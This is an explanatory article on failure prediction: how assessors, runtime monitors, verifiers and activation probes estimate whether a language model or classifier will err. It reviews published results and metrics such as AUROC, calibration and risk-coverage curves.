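# Can one model reliably predict the failures of another model?

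## What does it mean for one model to predict another's failures?

Failure prediction is the task of estimating whether a machine-learning model has made a mistake or is about to make one. The model being assessed is called the base model, though research on software agents and robots often calls it the policy. A second model, the failure predictor, uses information about a case to score how likely the base model is to get it wrong. People use these scores to decide which answers to release, which to send to a human reviewer, and when to stop a machine that is still acting. An engineer worked out a version of this idea in the 1950s, long before language models, for machines that read cheques.

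For language models, *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability that an answer is correct as P(correct | q, r), where q is the question and r is the response. The probability of failure is one minus that. Failure predictors differ mostly in the information they are given, which appears to the right of the bar. Some get only the question. Others also get the bare final answer, or the whole response with its reasoning. If a developer has access to the base model's internals, the predictor can also use the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. A small classifier fitted to activations is called a probe.

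### Before, during and after

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to buy a train ticket that gets her to a wedding in York by noon on Saturday.

Researchers call a predictor an assessor if it sees only the user's request, before the agent starts. It can't know what the agent will do this time, but it may have learned that this agent often fails when a journey has a fixed arrival time and a change of trains. A 20% risk of failure might be enough reason to give the job to a stronger model.

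A runtime monitor receives each of the agent's searches, pages and clicks as they happen. At the sixth step, the date box shows Sunday, the wrong day. Nobody has paid for anything yet, so a warning now saves the money. But many runs look wrong halfway through and then recover, and the agent may be about to fix the date itself.

When the agent reports that it has finished, a verifier reads the result and accepts or rejects it. For example, if a user needs a train to a noon wedding, the verifier can compare the booking confirmation with the request and find that the train arrives at 12:40. The verifier has the most information but comes last, so if the ticket is non-refundable, a correct rejection is too late to save the fare.

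A real system can fit more than one of these categories. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes a failure predictor used on a small drone that flew through a forest with a single forward camera. The predictor scored each frame from 0 to 1. When the score was above 0.5, the drone dropped its planned path and shifted position without turning, for three seconds at a time, until the images improved. The predictor is an assessor for any one frame, because its input is the image and not the depth map that the drone's vision system makes from it, but over the whole flight it is a runtime monitor.

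### Where failure labels come from

Training or testing a predictor requires knowing which cases were failures. This is easy with exam questions because they have known answers. Xiao and colleagues had language models write free-form answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A judge model with access to the correct answers graded the responses, so any mistakes it made became errors in the labels. Each single-model predictor then trained on roughly 10,000 graded responses.

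A robot's camera footage doesn't come with correct answers, so Daftry and colleagues used a better sensor to supply them. On data-collection flights, the drone carried a stereo camera pair next to its single camera, and the researchers treated the stereo depth as correct. They labeled each frame with the share of candidate flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly classified as safe or colliding. This spared them from marking hours of video by hand.

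Sometimes researchers have to decide what counts as a failure. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that label every pixel of an image, among others. These labels can be partly right, so the researchers had to choose how accurate an output must be to count as correct. For one of its measures, the paper set the threshold so that 65% of images passed. A different threshold would change which failures the same predictor has to find.

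Good base models also produce few failures to learn from. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, argues that catastrophic failures such as crashes are too rare for a model to learn to predict them directly from sensor data. Its method instead predicts perception errors, which are more common, and uses them to estimate navigation failures.

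A failure label refers to a particular base model, which distinguishes failure prediction from the detection of unusual inputs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may well correctly label an ape from a breed missing from its training data, yet it may mistake an ordinary bear for an ape. They complain that much of the research on unusual inputs has the stated goal of catching a classifier's errors but scores methods on whether they detect a change in the data. Under that scoring, a method is rewarded for treating the bear as normal, even though the classifier got it wrong.

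Failure prediction also differs from asking the base model how sure it is. The model's stated confidence can serve as a failure score and is easy to obtain, but it may not match the record of actual mistakes. A trained predictor learns from that record. In MMLU tests by Xiao and colleagues, a predictor built on Qwen3-8B separated right from wrong answers better than the confidence Llama3-70B gave for its own answers, even though Llama3-70B is almost nine times the size of Qwen3-8B.

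### Measuring a predictor

A predictor flags an output as a likely failure when the output's risk score exceeds a chosen threshold. The catch rate is the share of failures it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. Papers on verifiers often count correct answers as the positives, so they report the catch rate as the "true negative rate".

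Neither rate says how many alarms will be real. That depends on how often the base model fails in the first place. Take 1,000 answers of which 10 are wrong, and a predictor with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The predictor raises about 59 alarms and 9 of them are real, so a reviewer finds nothing wrong in more than five out of six. A perfect catch rate would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 14 alarms, 9 of them real. If the base model were worse, wrong 100 times in 1,000, the same predictor would raise 135 alarms and two thirds would be real.

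Accuracy isn't useful here either. A predictor that never flags a failure is right 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for the predictor in the table.

Many papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC compares failures with successes one pair at a time, it does not depend on how rare failures are. Even if the predictor in the table output only "flag" or "pass", its AUROC would be 0.925, which is high, but the reviewer would still have to check many false alarms.

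Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match the observed failure rates. About 20% of the cases given a 20% risk, for example, should be failures. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group cases by stated probability, take the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the observed failure rate in each group, and average these differences, weighting each by the size of its group. A well-calibrated predictor may still be unable to rank cases by risk. If 10 of 1,000 answers are failures, a predictor that assigns a 1% risk to every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random ranking.

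Xiao and colleagues measured both calibration and ranking for answers by Llama3.1-8B. Prompting a model for a percentage gave a calibration error of 0.160 and an AUROC of 0.805. Their predictor, trained on graded answers from eight models, had a calibration error of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.890. Training improved the ranking considerably and the calibration much more.

The risk-coverage curve comes closest to showing what an operator wants to know. It plots the error rate among the cases you keep (the risk) against the share you keep (the coverage) as you withhold the cases with the highest risk scores. In the table, withholding the flagged answers leaves a coverage of 94% and lowers the error rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The predictor is therefore useful despite its many false alarms, provided that someone has time to review the 59 flagged answers.

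### From the reject option to learned predictors

C. K. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) describes a design for machines that read printed characters on business documents, where the main worry was undetected errors. The design has one channel for each character and one more for rejecting an input instead of classifying it. VisionBib's bibliography page *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits the paper with introducing rejection into classification.

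The rule is short. Compute the probability of each character given the signal, accept the likeliest if its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise reject. In a 1970 paper in the same collection, Chow tied the threshold t to costs:

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of being correct) / (cost of an error − cost of being correct)

If a manual check costs $1, an unnoticed error costs $50 and a correct reading costs nothing, then t is 0.02, and the machine should hold back any character with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. Chow also showed that removing one more error takes about 1/t more rejections. That is about fifty at t = 0.02, but far fewer for the first errors removed, when t is still high.

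The same paper shows that an operator can calculate the error rate from the rejection curve alone, without finding a single error. But all of this holds only if the probabilities are the true ones. Chow assumed that the statistics of the printing noise were known, and conceded in 1957 that a realistic estimate of them is usually hard to get. The final step of a modern neural network, called softmax, also produces numbers that sum to one, but they need not be true probabilities.

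One response is to ignore the base model's numbers and learn to predict its failures from its inputs. ALERT, a 2014 system by Zhang and colleagues, fitted a standard classifier or regression model to general features of an image, such as colour and texture, and predicted how well a vision program would do on it without running the program. Zhang and colleagues gave three reasons for predicting errors separately instead of using the same information to improve the vision program. Some vision programs do not learn at all, knowing that a pixel labelling is wrong is little help in finding the right one among countless alternatives, and ordinary training rewards correct labels rather than accurate confidence. ALERT did clearly better than chance. Where the base program had its own confidence score, that score often did better still, and adding the two scores together beat both.

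*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) predicts a classifier's failures from the classifier's internal features. The usual confidence score is the probability of the class the classifier picked. Because this is the largest of the class probabilities, it tends to be high even when the pick is wrong. If a classifier gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog", and the animal is a dog, the usual score is 0.6, but the probability of the true class is 0.3, which is a much better sign of an error. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction and one below 1/K guarantees an error. In between, either is possible.

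Nobody knows the true class when the classifier is in use, so Corbière and colleagues trained a small add-on network, ConfidNet, to estimate that probability from the classifier's internal features. It beat the usual score on every dataset they tried, though often by only a little. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921. The scarcity of failures was again a problem. They trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images, and when they tried a held-out tenth of the data instead, performance fell on most of the datasets. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, thresholds the score to make a decision, as with the reject option.

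Jaeger and colleagues later compared ConfidNet and a range of rival methods on six image datasets, including corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the plain softmax score across that range. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which amounts to the average error rate among the kept cases over all thresholds. On wildlife-camera photographs, this was 0.143 for ConfidNet and 0.062 for the softmax score, though ConfidNet did better on one set of biomedical images.

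They also found that the baseline's score is often too low because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very confident scores to exactly 1, which erases their order. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. An increase that size could erase ConfidNet's gain on the same dataset, which is many times smaller. These results are for image classifiers, and a large language model checking another one has knowledge of its own that ConfidNet lacked. Still, researchers who propose a new failure predictor ought to show that it beats whichever available confidence score needs the least compute, properly calculated.

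### What "reliably" can mean

In the weakest sense, one model predicts another's failures if its predictions are accurate on cases from the same source as its training data. The 2019 results for ConfidNet show this kind of accuracy. Accuracy on new kinds of cases is a stronger claim, and it did not hold for several learned scores when Jaeger and colleagues changed the images.

Accuracy on cases where the base model is confidently wrong is a separate measure, and a high average can hide a predictor's failure on them. In the earlier example of ten wrong answers in a thousand, suppose the base model showed low confidence in nine of them and high confidence in the tenth. A predictor that only copies the base model's confidence would catch the nine, for a 90% catch rate, but miss the one error that people would have had no reason to check.

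Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this. In one set of experiments, the base models judged attributes, such as whether a person in a photograph is wearing sunglasses. A wrong answer counted as a failure only if the model had been confident in it, with a probability below 0.25 or above 0.75. ALERT predicted these failures better than the models' own confidence scores did on most of the four datasets, partly because the definition excludes the errors that a confidence score could have caught. Still, a second model is most useful for catching confident errors, though it can help only to the extent that it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

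## Can failure be predicted from the question alone?

Predicting a failure before the base model starts saves all the compute the attempt would use. But evidence is most limited at this stage, because an assessor has only the question.

### Building an assessor

A simple way to predict failure from the question alone is to run the base model on a few thousand questions with known answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a classifier to predict the mark from the question. The classifier can then score a new question without running the base model.

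*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assessor for language models that tidy data. For example, a user with a column of dates in a dozen formats converts a few by hand, and GPT-3 converts the rest. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were 54 yes-or-no facts about each piece of text, such as whether it starts with a digit or contains a dot, along with the size of the base model and the number of worked examples in the prompt. After training on 194,000 graded attempts by 26 models, it reached an AUROC of 0.916 on new attempts by GPT-3. GPT-3's own confidence reached 0.929, but it is available only after running GPT-3.

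The 0.916 slightly overstates how well failure can be predicted from the question alone. The GPT-3 prompts contained zero to ten worked examples, and the largest GPT-3 went from 56% correct with one example to almost 90% with ten. The number of examples therefore ranks the attempts by likely success fairly well, without using any information from the question.

Zhou and colleagues write an assessor as a conditional probability, using a definition published the same year:

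R̂(r | π, μ)

Here π is a profile of the system, μ is the problem it is given, and r is the result. The hat marks an estimate. If results are either right (1) or wrong (0), the risk of failure is 1 − R̂(r = 1 | π, μ). An assessor for a single base model can omit π, because π never changes.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to predict its own success from the question. The model predicts P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that an answer sampled from it with some randomness is correct. They had a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". Then they added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label.

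When trained only on trivia, P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.864. Its AUROC was lower on most other tasks, at 0.687 for writing Python functions, 0.624 for GSM8K (a set of school maths word problems) and 0.606 for guessing the last word of a passage, but it reached 0.928 for basic arithmetic. Training on all of these tasks except GSM8K raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752, so variety in the training questions helped even on a task that was not among them.

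P(IK) also depends on what else is in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

A predictor could do much of this by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, and compared the scores on trivia questions that only one of the models could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was higher on the questions that only B got right, by about the same amount. So the predictors had learned something specific to their own model, but not much.

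When deciding whether to run the base model, it hardly matters whether a predictor detects general difficulty or the model's own weaknesses, because a question that is hard for everyone is hard for that model too. The distinction matters more for claims that models know their own limits. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that most studies predicting the outcome of a model's reasoning from its activations do not control for problem difficulty, even though difficulty can be read from those same activations.

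### A probe on the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much lighter method than retraining a model. The base model reads a question, and the researchers save its activations at the last token of the question, before it writes anything. Then it answers and they grade the answer. After thousands of questions, they average the activations for the questions it got right, and separately for the ones it got wrong. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

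w = m_right − m_wrong

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

The vectors m_right and m_wrong are the two averages, m is the point halfway between them, and h is the new question's activations. A positive score means h is on the same side of m as the average for questions the model got right. The only setting to choose is which layer to read, and the best layer was usually near the middle or later. The method needs little data, since 2,560 graded questions worked as well as 48,540.

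They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. The test questions also covered birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, Olympic gold medals, simple sums and GSM8K. For comparison, they trained a text assessor on the same trivia questions. It was a logistic regression on an OpenAI embedding of the text, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The table gives the range across the six base models.

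| Test questions | Text assessor, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Probe's gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.83 | −6 to +7 |
| Birth years | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.83 | +6 to +13 |
| Cities | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.88 | +7 to +22 |
| Simple sums | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.78 to 0.86 | +29 to +51 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.77 | −4 to +20 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 | −7 to +2 |

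On TriviaQA, the text assessor beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible text classifier, built from boosted decision trees, beat it for all six. But on the other factual questions, about birth years, cities and medals, the boosted trees did worse than the plain logistic regression for every model.

The probe's large gain over the text assessor on simple sums was measured against a weak baseline. The text assessor had trained only on trivia, and for five of the six models it ranked the sums worse than guessing would. Asking the largest model for a percentage also beat the probe on the sums, by 0.913 to 0.835.

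The probe trained on trivia was close to useless on the word problems in GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact and working through a calculation may correspond to different directions inside the model. That seems plausible, because probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well on every dataset.

Their examples suggest what the probe picks up. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin had the highest scores. The lowest scores overall tended to go to questions where a model replied that it didn't know. But the question about A. A. Milne also scored very high, even though the model answered 1892, ten years too late. The score seems to follow how famous the person is, which is a good guide to whether the model has learned the date at all but not to whether it will get the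 digits right.

### New models and unfamiliar questions

An assessor trained for one base model is out of date when the developer replaces that model, and grading thousands of new answers is expensive. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, looked for a way to reuse the results of older models. They picked 100 reference questions and recorded which ones each older model got right. This record became the model's profile, the π in the definition above. They trained a single classifier on the profiles and features of the questions. To predict whether a new model will answer a question correctly, you run the model on the 100 reference questions, then give the classifier the resulting profile and the features of the question.

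One test used 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets. The shared assessor was trained on the results of OpenAI's older models, up to GPT-3.5, and predicted the results of four versions of GPT-4. On questions from familiar datasets, it did only slightly worse than an assessor trained on thousands of the new model's own results. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or factor analysis.

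Then they held out whole kinds of question, for instance by training assessors without arithmetic questions and testing them on arithmetic. Accuracy generally fell, including for assessors trained on the new model's own results, and no method was consistently best. The results were also erratic. Held-out arithmetic was one of the easier cases for the main assessors, yet a variant that differed only in using random reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4 on it.

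The paper suggests that randomness in language models may limit how predictable they are on new material. I doubt that randomness explains much of the drop.

The assessors more likely did worse on unfamiliar questions because they had learned patterns particular to their training datasets than because the base models' answers were random. The base models ran at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and the same assessors did well on familiar questions put to the same models. The richer OpenAI embeddings were the best features on familiar questions, but simpler word-based features often beat them on unfamiliar ones. The boosted trees similarly lost their lead outside TriviaQA.

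*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores a base model and its assessor as a pair. It scores them together because an assessor could predict perfectly for a model that always fails, and the model's score alone doesn't measure whether anyone can tell when to trust it.

The benchmark plots the base model's accuracy on the questions the assessor accepts against the share it rejects, which is the risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed. An operator chooses a tolerable error rate, say 10%, and reads off the largest share of questions the model and assessor can accept within it. The paper calls this share the predictably valid region. At a 10% tolerance, the region is practically empty for a model that is right 80% of the time but has an assessor that only guesses, because rejecting questions at random leaves the error rate at about 20%.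 A model that is right only 60% of the time but has a perfect assessor can accept at least 60% of the questions.

The researchers paired each of 41 base models with 12 text-only assessors, for 492 pairs in total. They trained the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Most assessors did slightly better or slightly worse than guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The strongest base model, a version of GPT-4o, got about 75% of the questions right. The best pairs could accept a good share of questions at a 20% tolerance, but far fewer at 10% and almost none below 5%. The results were even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on.

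In one of the worst misses by one of the best pairs, the assessor gave GPT-4o a 36% chance of correctly answering a long legal puzzle about a man who enters an employee's house to look for stolen computers, and GPT-4o got it right. Several of the other questions where the assessor wrongly doubted GPT-4o were also long and about law. The questions where the assessor was most confident and GPT-4o failed were short, and many looked easy, the kind whose answers people are least likely to check. An assessor that had learned to treat long law questions as hard would produce this pattern.

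### What a question can't reveal

A question's topic, its difficulty and the gaps in a model's knowledge are all fixed before the model answers, but whether the model slips on a particular attempt is not. If a model gets a question right in 20 of 30 tries, the best possible forecast for each try is a 67% chance of success, and no assessor can tell from the question which tries will fail.

This puts a ceiling on AUROC that is lower than it may seem. Suppose the base model has a 90% chance of success on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, and an assessor knows exactly which are which. The assessor is perfectly calibrated, and no other could do better from the question alone. But its AUROC for single attempts is only 0.74, because the base model fails some of the easy questions and gets some of the hard ones right. An AUROC of 0.7 could therefore mean a poor assessor or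 a nearly perfect one. Distinguishing the two requires running the base model several times on each question to see how much its results vary.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which mostly removes this kind of luck. Another option is to predict whether the majority answer from several attempts is correct. Neither target was reliably easier to predict in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two on maths problems. For one small Qwen model, the probe's AUROC was 0.68 for the single zero-temperature answer and 0.85 for the majority of five. For another, trained specially for maths, it was 0.84 for the single answer and 0.76 for the majority.

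### Reasoning models

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer make question-only prediction harder to test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. The researchers had to switch reasoning off for this test, since a reasoning model can work out the solution in its hidden reasoning and then report how it went, instead of predicting from the question alone.

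A probe avoids the problem because it reads the activations before the first token of reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes this way on GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. They trained the probes directly on maths results, avoiding the transfer from trivia that failed on GSM8K. Each outcome was based on the majority of five answers, and the figures are averages over three maths tests.

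| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe, AUROC | Word-frequency classifier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it solved more problems and its remaining failures became harder to predict. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought the score back up to 0.76 at high reasoning effort. According to the paper, this suggests that the information is still there but is encoded less linearly.

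The averages of 0.64 and 0.76 are less reliable than they look. One of the three tests is AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B got 28 of them right at high effort. One of the three scores in each average therefore depends on how the probe ranked just two failures.

A larger test gives better evidence of the decline. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 2,975 problems from American school competitions and predicted what share of five attempts at each problem would succeed. The rank correlation between prediction and result, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship, fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The small neural network's correlation fell further, from 0.44 to 0.11, so its recovery on the other tests may not mean much. Some decline is expected when a model solves more problems on all five attempts, because success rates then vary less.

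The word-frequency classifier, which doesn't use the activations, also declined, from 0.42 to 0.25. That suggests the outcome is harder to predict from the question alone when the model has more time to think. One reason may be that long reasoning lets the model solve many of the problems that people find hard. The same activations predicted difficulty for human students at every level of effort, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84, but human difficulty became a weaker guide to where the model would fail as effort increased. GPT-OSS-20B is small by the standards of late 2026, and it is unclear whether the decline continues in much stronger models.

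On programming problems, the probe did modestly better than a baseline that counted words in the problem text. The probe's AUROC was about 0.9 for two small Qwen coding models and about 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the baseline came within about six points of it for all three.

*RPRA* (2026) has models predict, before answering and without a probe, what score a judge model will give them. Reasoning models were often better at this, perhaps because they could work on the answer first. Small models did no better than guessing, and their results varied greatly between datasets. Their predictions improved by an average of up to 55% when the prompt included a "report card" of the model's past scores, and by up to 52% after fine-tuning. The report card is roughly equivalent to an assessor's training data, since both record which kinds of question a model has answered badly before.

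Even a mediocre assessor can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options (two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels) and routed each problem to the option with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less. On GSM8K, the router settled on one of the 7-billion-parameter models, which scored 94.5% for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40 with GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. The two models' average scores and prices are enough to make that choice, without predicting success on each question.

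## Does a model know its own errors better than an outside model does?

A probe needs the base model's activations, which a company that uses the model through an API usually can't see. If those activations hold information about errors that is available nowhere else, there is a limit to how accurately any outside model can predict those errors. Otherwise, one company's model can check another's, and records of old models' mistakes can help predict the mistakes of new ones.

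The evidence mostly favours outside predictors. Small and mid-sized models seem to have only a little private information about which facts they will get wrong, and the main study to look for such information in mathematics found none.

### Swapping the predictors

Xiao and colleagues ran the most direct test. They call a model trained to predict correctness a correctness model. Each training example contains a question, the name of the model that answered it, the response, and a yes-or-no question about whether the response is correct. Training fits the correctness model's probability of "yes" to the recorded grades, and that probability is its score. To build an assessor, they leave out the response and ask whether the named model will answer correctly.

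Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were each trained in this way to predict both itself and the other on MMLU. The two models have the same number of layers and width, so the training should affect them about equally.

| Predictor | Base model | Question only, AUROC | Question and response, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
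| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's errors much better than Llama did when both could see Llama's response. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%, so Qwen more often has the right answer to compare with the response. Without the response, Qwen couldn't make that comparison, and the two models predicted Llama's errors about equally well. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged access to their own correctness.

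The paper's main evidence for this is accuracy, but when the four predictors were not given the response, they were only about as accurate as a predictor that never flags a failure.

The AUROC figures are more informative, and they are consistent with a little self-knowledge. Qwen beat Llama by 0.031 at predicting Qwen's errors, but by only 0.006 at predicting Llama's. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, the two margins should be similar. Two other pairs of models in the paper show the same pattern more weakly. The differences are small and the paper gives no error margins for them, so they could be noise.

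The pattern reverses when the models are shown the response. Qwen's lead over Llama was smaller on Qwen's own answers (0.054) than on Llama's (0.087). This makes sense, because a model that answers wrongly for lack of knowledge will also find it hard to recognise that the answer is wrong.

### One predictor for many models

If self-prediction has so little advantage, a developer can pool the records of many models. Xiao and colleagues did this with their eight-model predictor, built on Qwen3-8B, which they call a generalized correctness model. They compared it with eight separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned on one model's answers. The pooled predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866 on MMLU, against 0.825 for the separate ones, and was better for all eight base models. One of the eight was Qwen3-8B itself, for which the predictor trained only on its own answers scored 0.835 and the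 pooled one scored 0.867.

Part of that lead comes from longer training, since the pooled predictor trains on eight times as many examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving, the lead on Llama3.1-8B's answers fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

For Llama3.1-8B, the pooled predictor's AUROC rose from 0.781 with the question alone to 0.852 with the chosen answer letter added and 0.890 with the full response. The letter lets the predictor check the answer against its own knowledge, and the full response adds wording that may sound more or less sure. Removing the base model's name from the version with the question and letter lowered AUROC by only 0.005. Most of what the predictor learned therefore seems to apply to any model, which a developer would want before using it on a new one.

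Two models that the pooled predictor had never seen gave it a proper test:

| Base model | Its own confidence, AUROC | Predictor trained on it, AUROC | Pooled predictor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The pooled predictor was much better than Phi-3-mini's own confidence at predicting that model's errors. Qwen3-32B's own confidence ranked its answers almost as well as the pooled predictor did, so the predictor mainly improved calibration, reducing the calibration error from 0.074 to 0.029.

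Switching to new questions hurt the predictions more than switching to new models did. When the researchers applied the predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA answers, its AUROC was 0.896, practically the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA. But its calibration error was 0.105, against 0.023. They then used 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, to fit a curve from the predictor's probabilities to the observed success rates. The calibration error dropped to 0.031. The AUROC stayed at 0.896 because the curve changed the probabilities but not the ranking.

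An operator who sends the riskiest tenth of answers to a reviewer could skip this step, but one who holds back every answer with more than a 2% risk of error could not. Both tests consist largely of general-knowledge questions, so the change of subject between them is fairly small.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) predicts an unseen model's failures from other models' results, without reading any answers. Saban took pass-or-fail results for 18 models, kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, and grouped tasks that the same models tended to fail. Saban then held out one model at a time and predicted which groups of tasks it would mostly fail. Copying the record of the most similar remaining model gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the others.

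These predictions cover groups of tasks, so a developer can use them to find where a model is weak but not to decide which answers to withhold. Saban also makes no claim about models much stronger than those in the pool, which is a serious limit when the newest model needs monitoring most.

The failure labels look doubtful too. The paper reports that all four leading models, including GPT-5.4, failed 356 of 500 MMLU questions and 453 of 500 short Python tasks. Qwen2.5-72B, a much older model, gets 83.5% of MMLU right, so faulty marking is a more likely explanation than a collapse in ability. Marking all the models in the same faulty way would also make them resemble one another, which could have inflated the 0.88.

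### What agreement hides

Two models can look interchangeable as predictors simply because they tend to get the same questions right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A predictor that could tell perfectly whether Gemma will get a factual question right, but had no information about Llama, would therefore still be right about Llama about 80% of the time. Private information in Llama's activations could only improve on that predictor in the remaining 20% of cases, where one model is right and the other is wrong.

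The researchers used question-only probes, like those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on the activations of Gemma, Qwen and an embedding model reading the same question. Over all questions, Llama's and Qwen's own activations predicted their correctness no better than the outside models' activations did. Gemma's own activations did slightly better on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor for the other two models, so its advantage may come from representing the question better, not from self-knowledge.

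They then scored the same probes on the disagreement subset (the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong) without retraining them. Exactly one model is right on each of these questions, so a probe retrained on them could score well just by predicting whether the outside model was right and reversing the answer.

On this subset, a model's own activations predicted its errors better than the best outside source did in all nine factual tests (three models on three datasets). They had no advantage in mathematics.

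The paper puts the factual gap at about 5%. That is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

gap closed = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

The gap is much smaller in plain AUROC. In a second round of tests, which added Qwen3-32B, the significant differences ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over each network's layers. On the Mintaka dataset, the advantage was no longer significant for two of the three original models, and Qwen3-32B had no advantage.

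The scores themselves are low, and can be calculated from the two ways of stating the gap. On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe led the outside probe by 0.034, or 6.8% of the outside probe's distance from a perfect score. The outside probe must therefore have scored about 0.50, and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same arithmetic puts the self-probes between roughly 0.49 and 0.57 across the factual tests, and none much above 0.6 even at the best layer. A probe that has only private information to go on therefore does barely better than guessing.

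Even this small gap probably overstates the practical benefit. Suppose Gemma's activations reveal whether Gemma remembers a fact. A probe trained on them to predict Llama's success learns to predict that Llama will succeed when Gemma remembers the fact, because the two models usually agree. In the disagreement subset, Llama always fails when Gemma succeeds, so this pattern lowers the outside probe's score. The gap is still evidence that activations hold information specific to one model. But an operator facing ordinary questions would gain much less by switching from an outside probe to an inside one, since the difference on the full factual tests ranged from −0.014 to +0.021.

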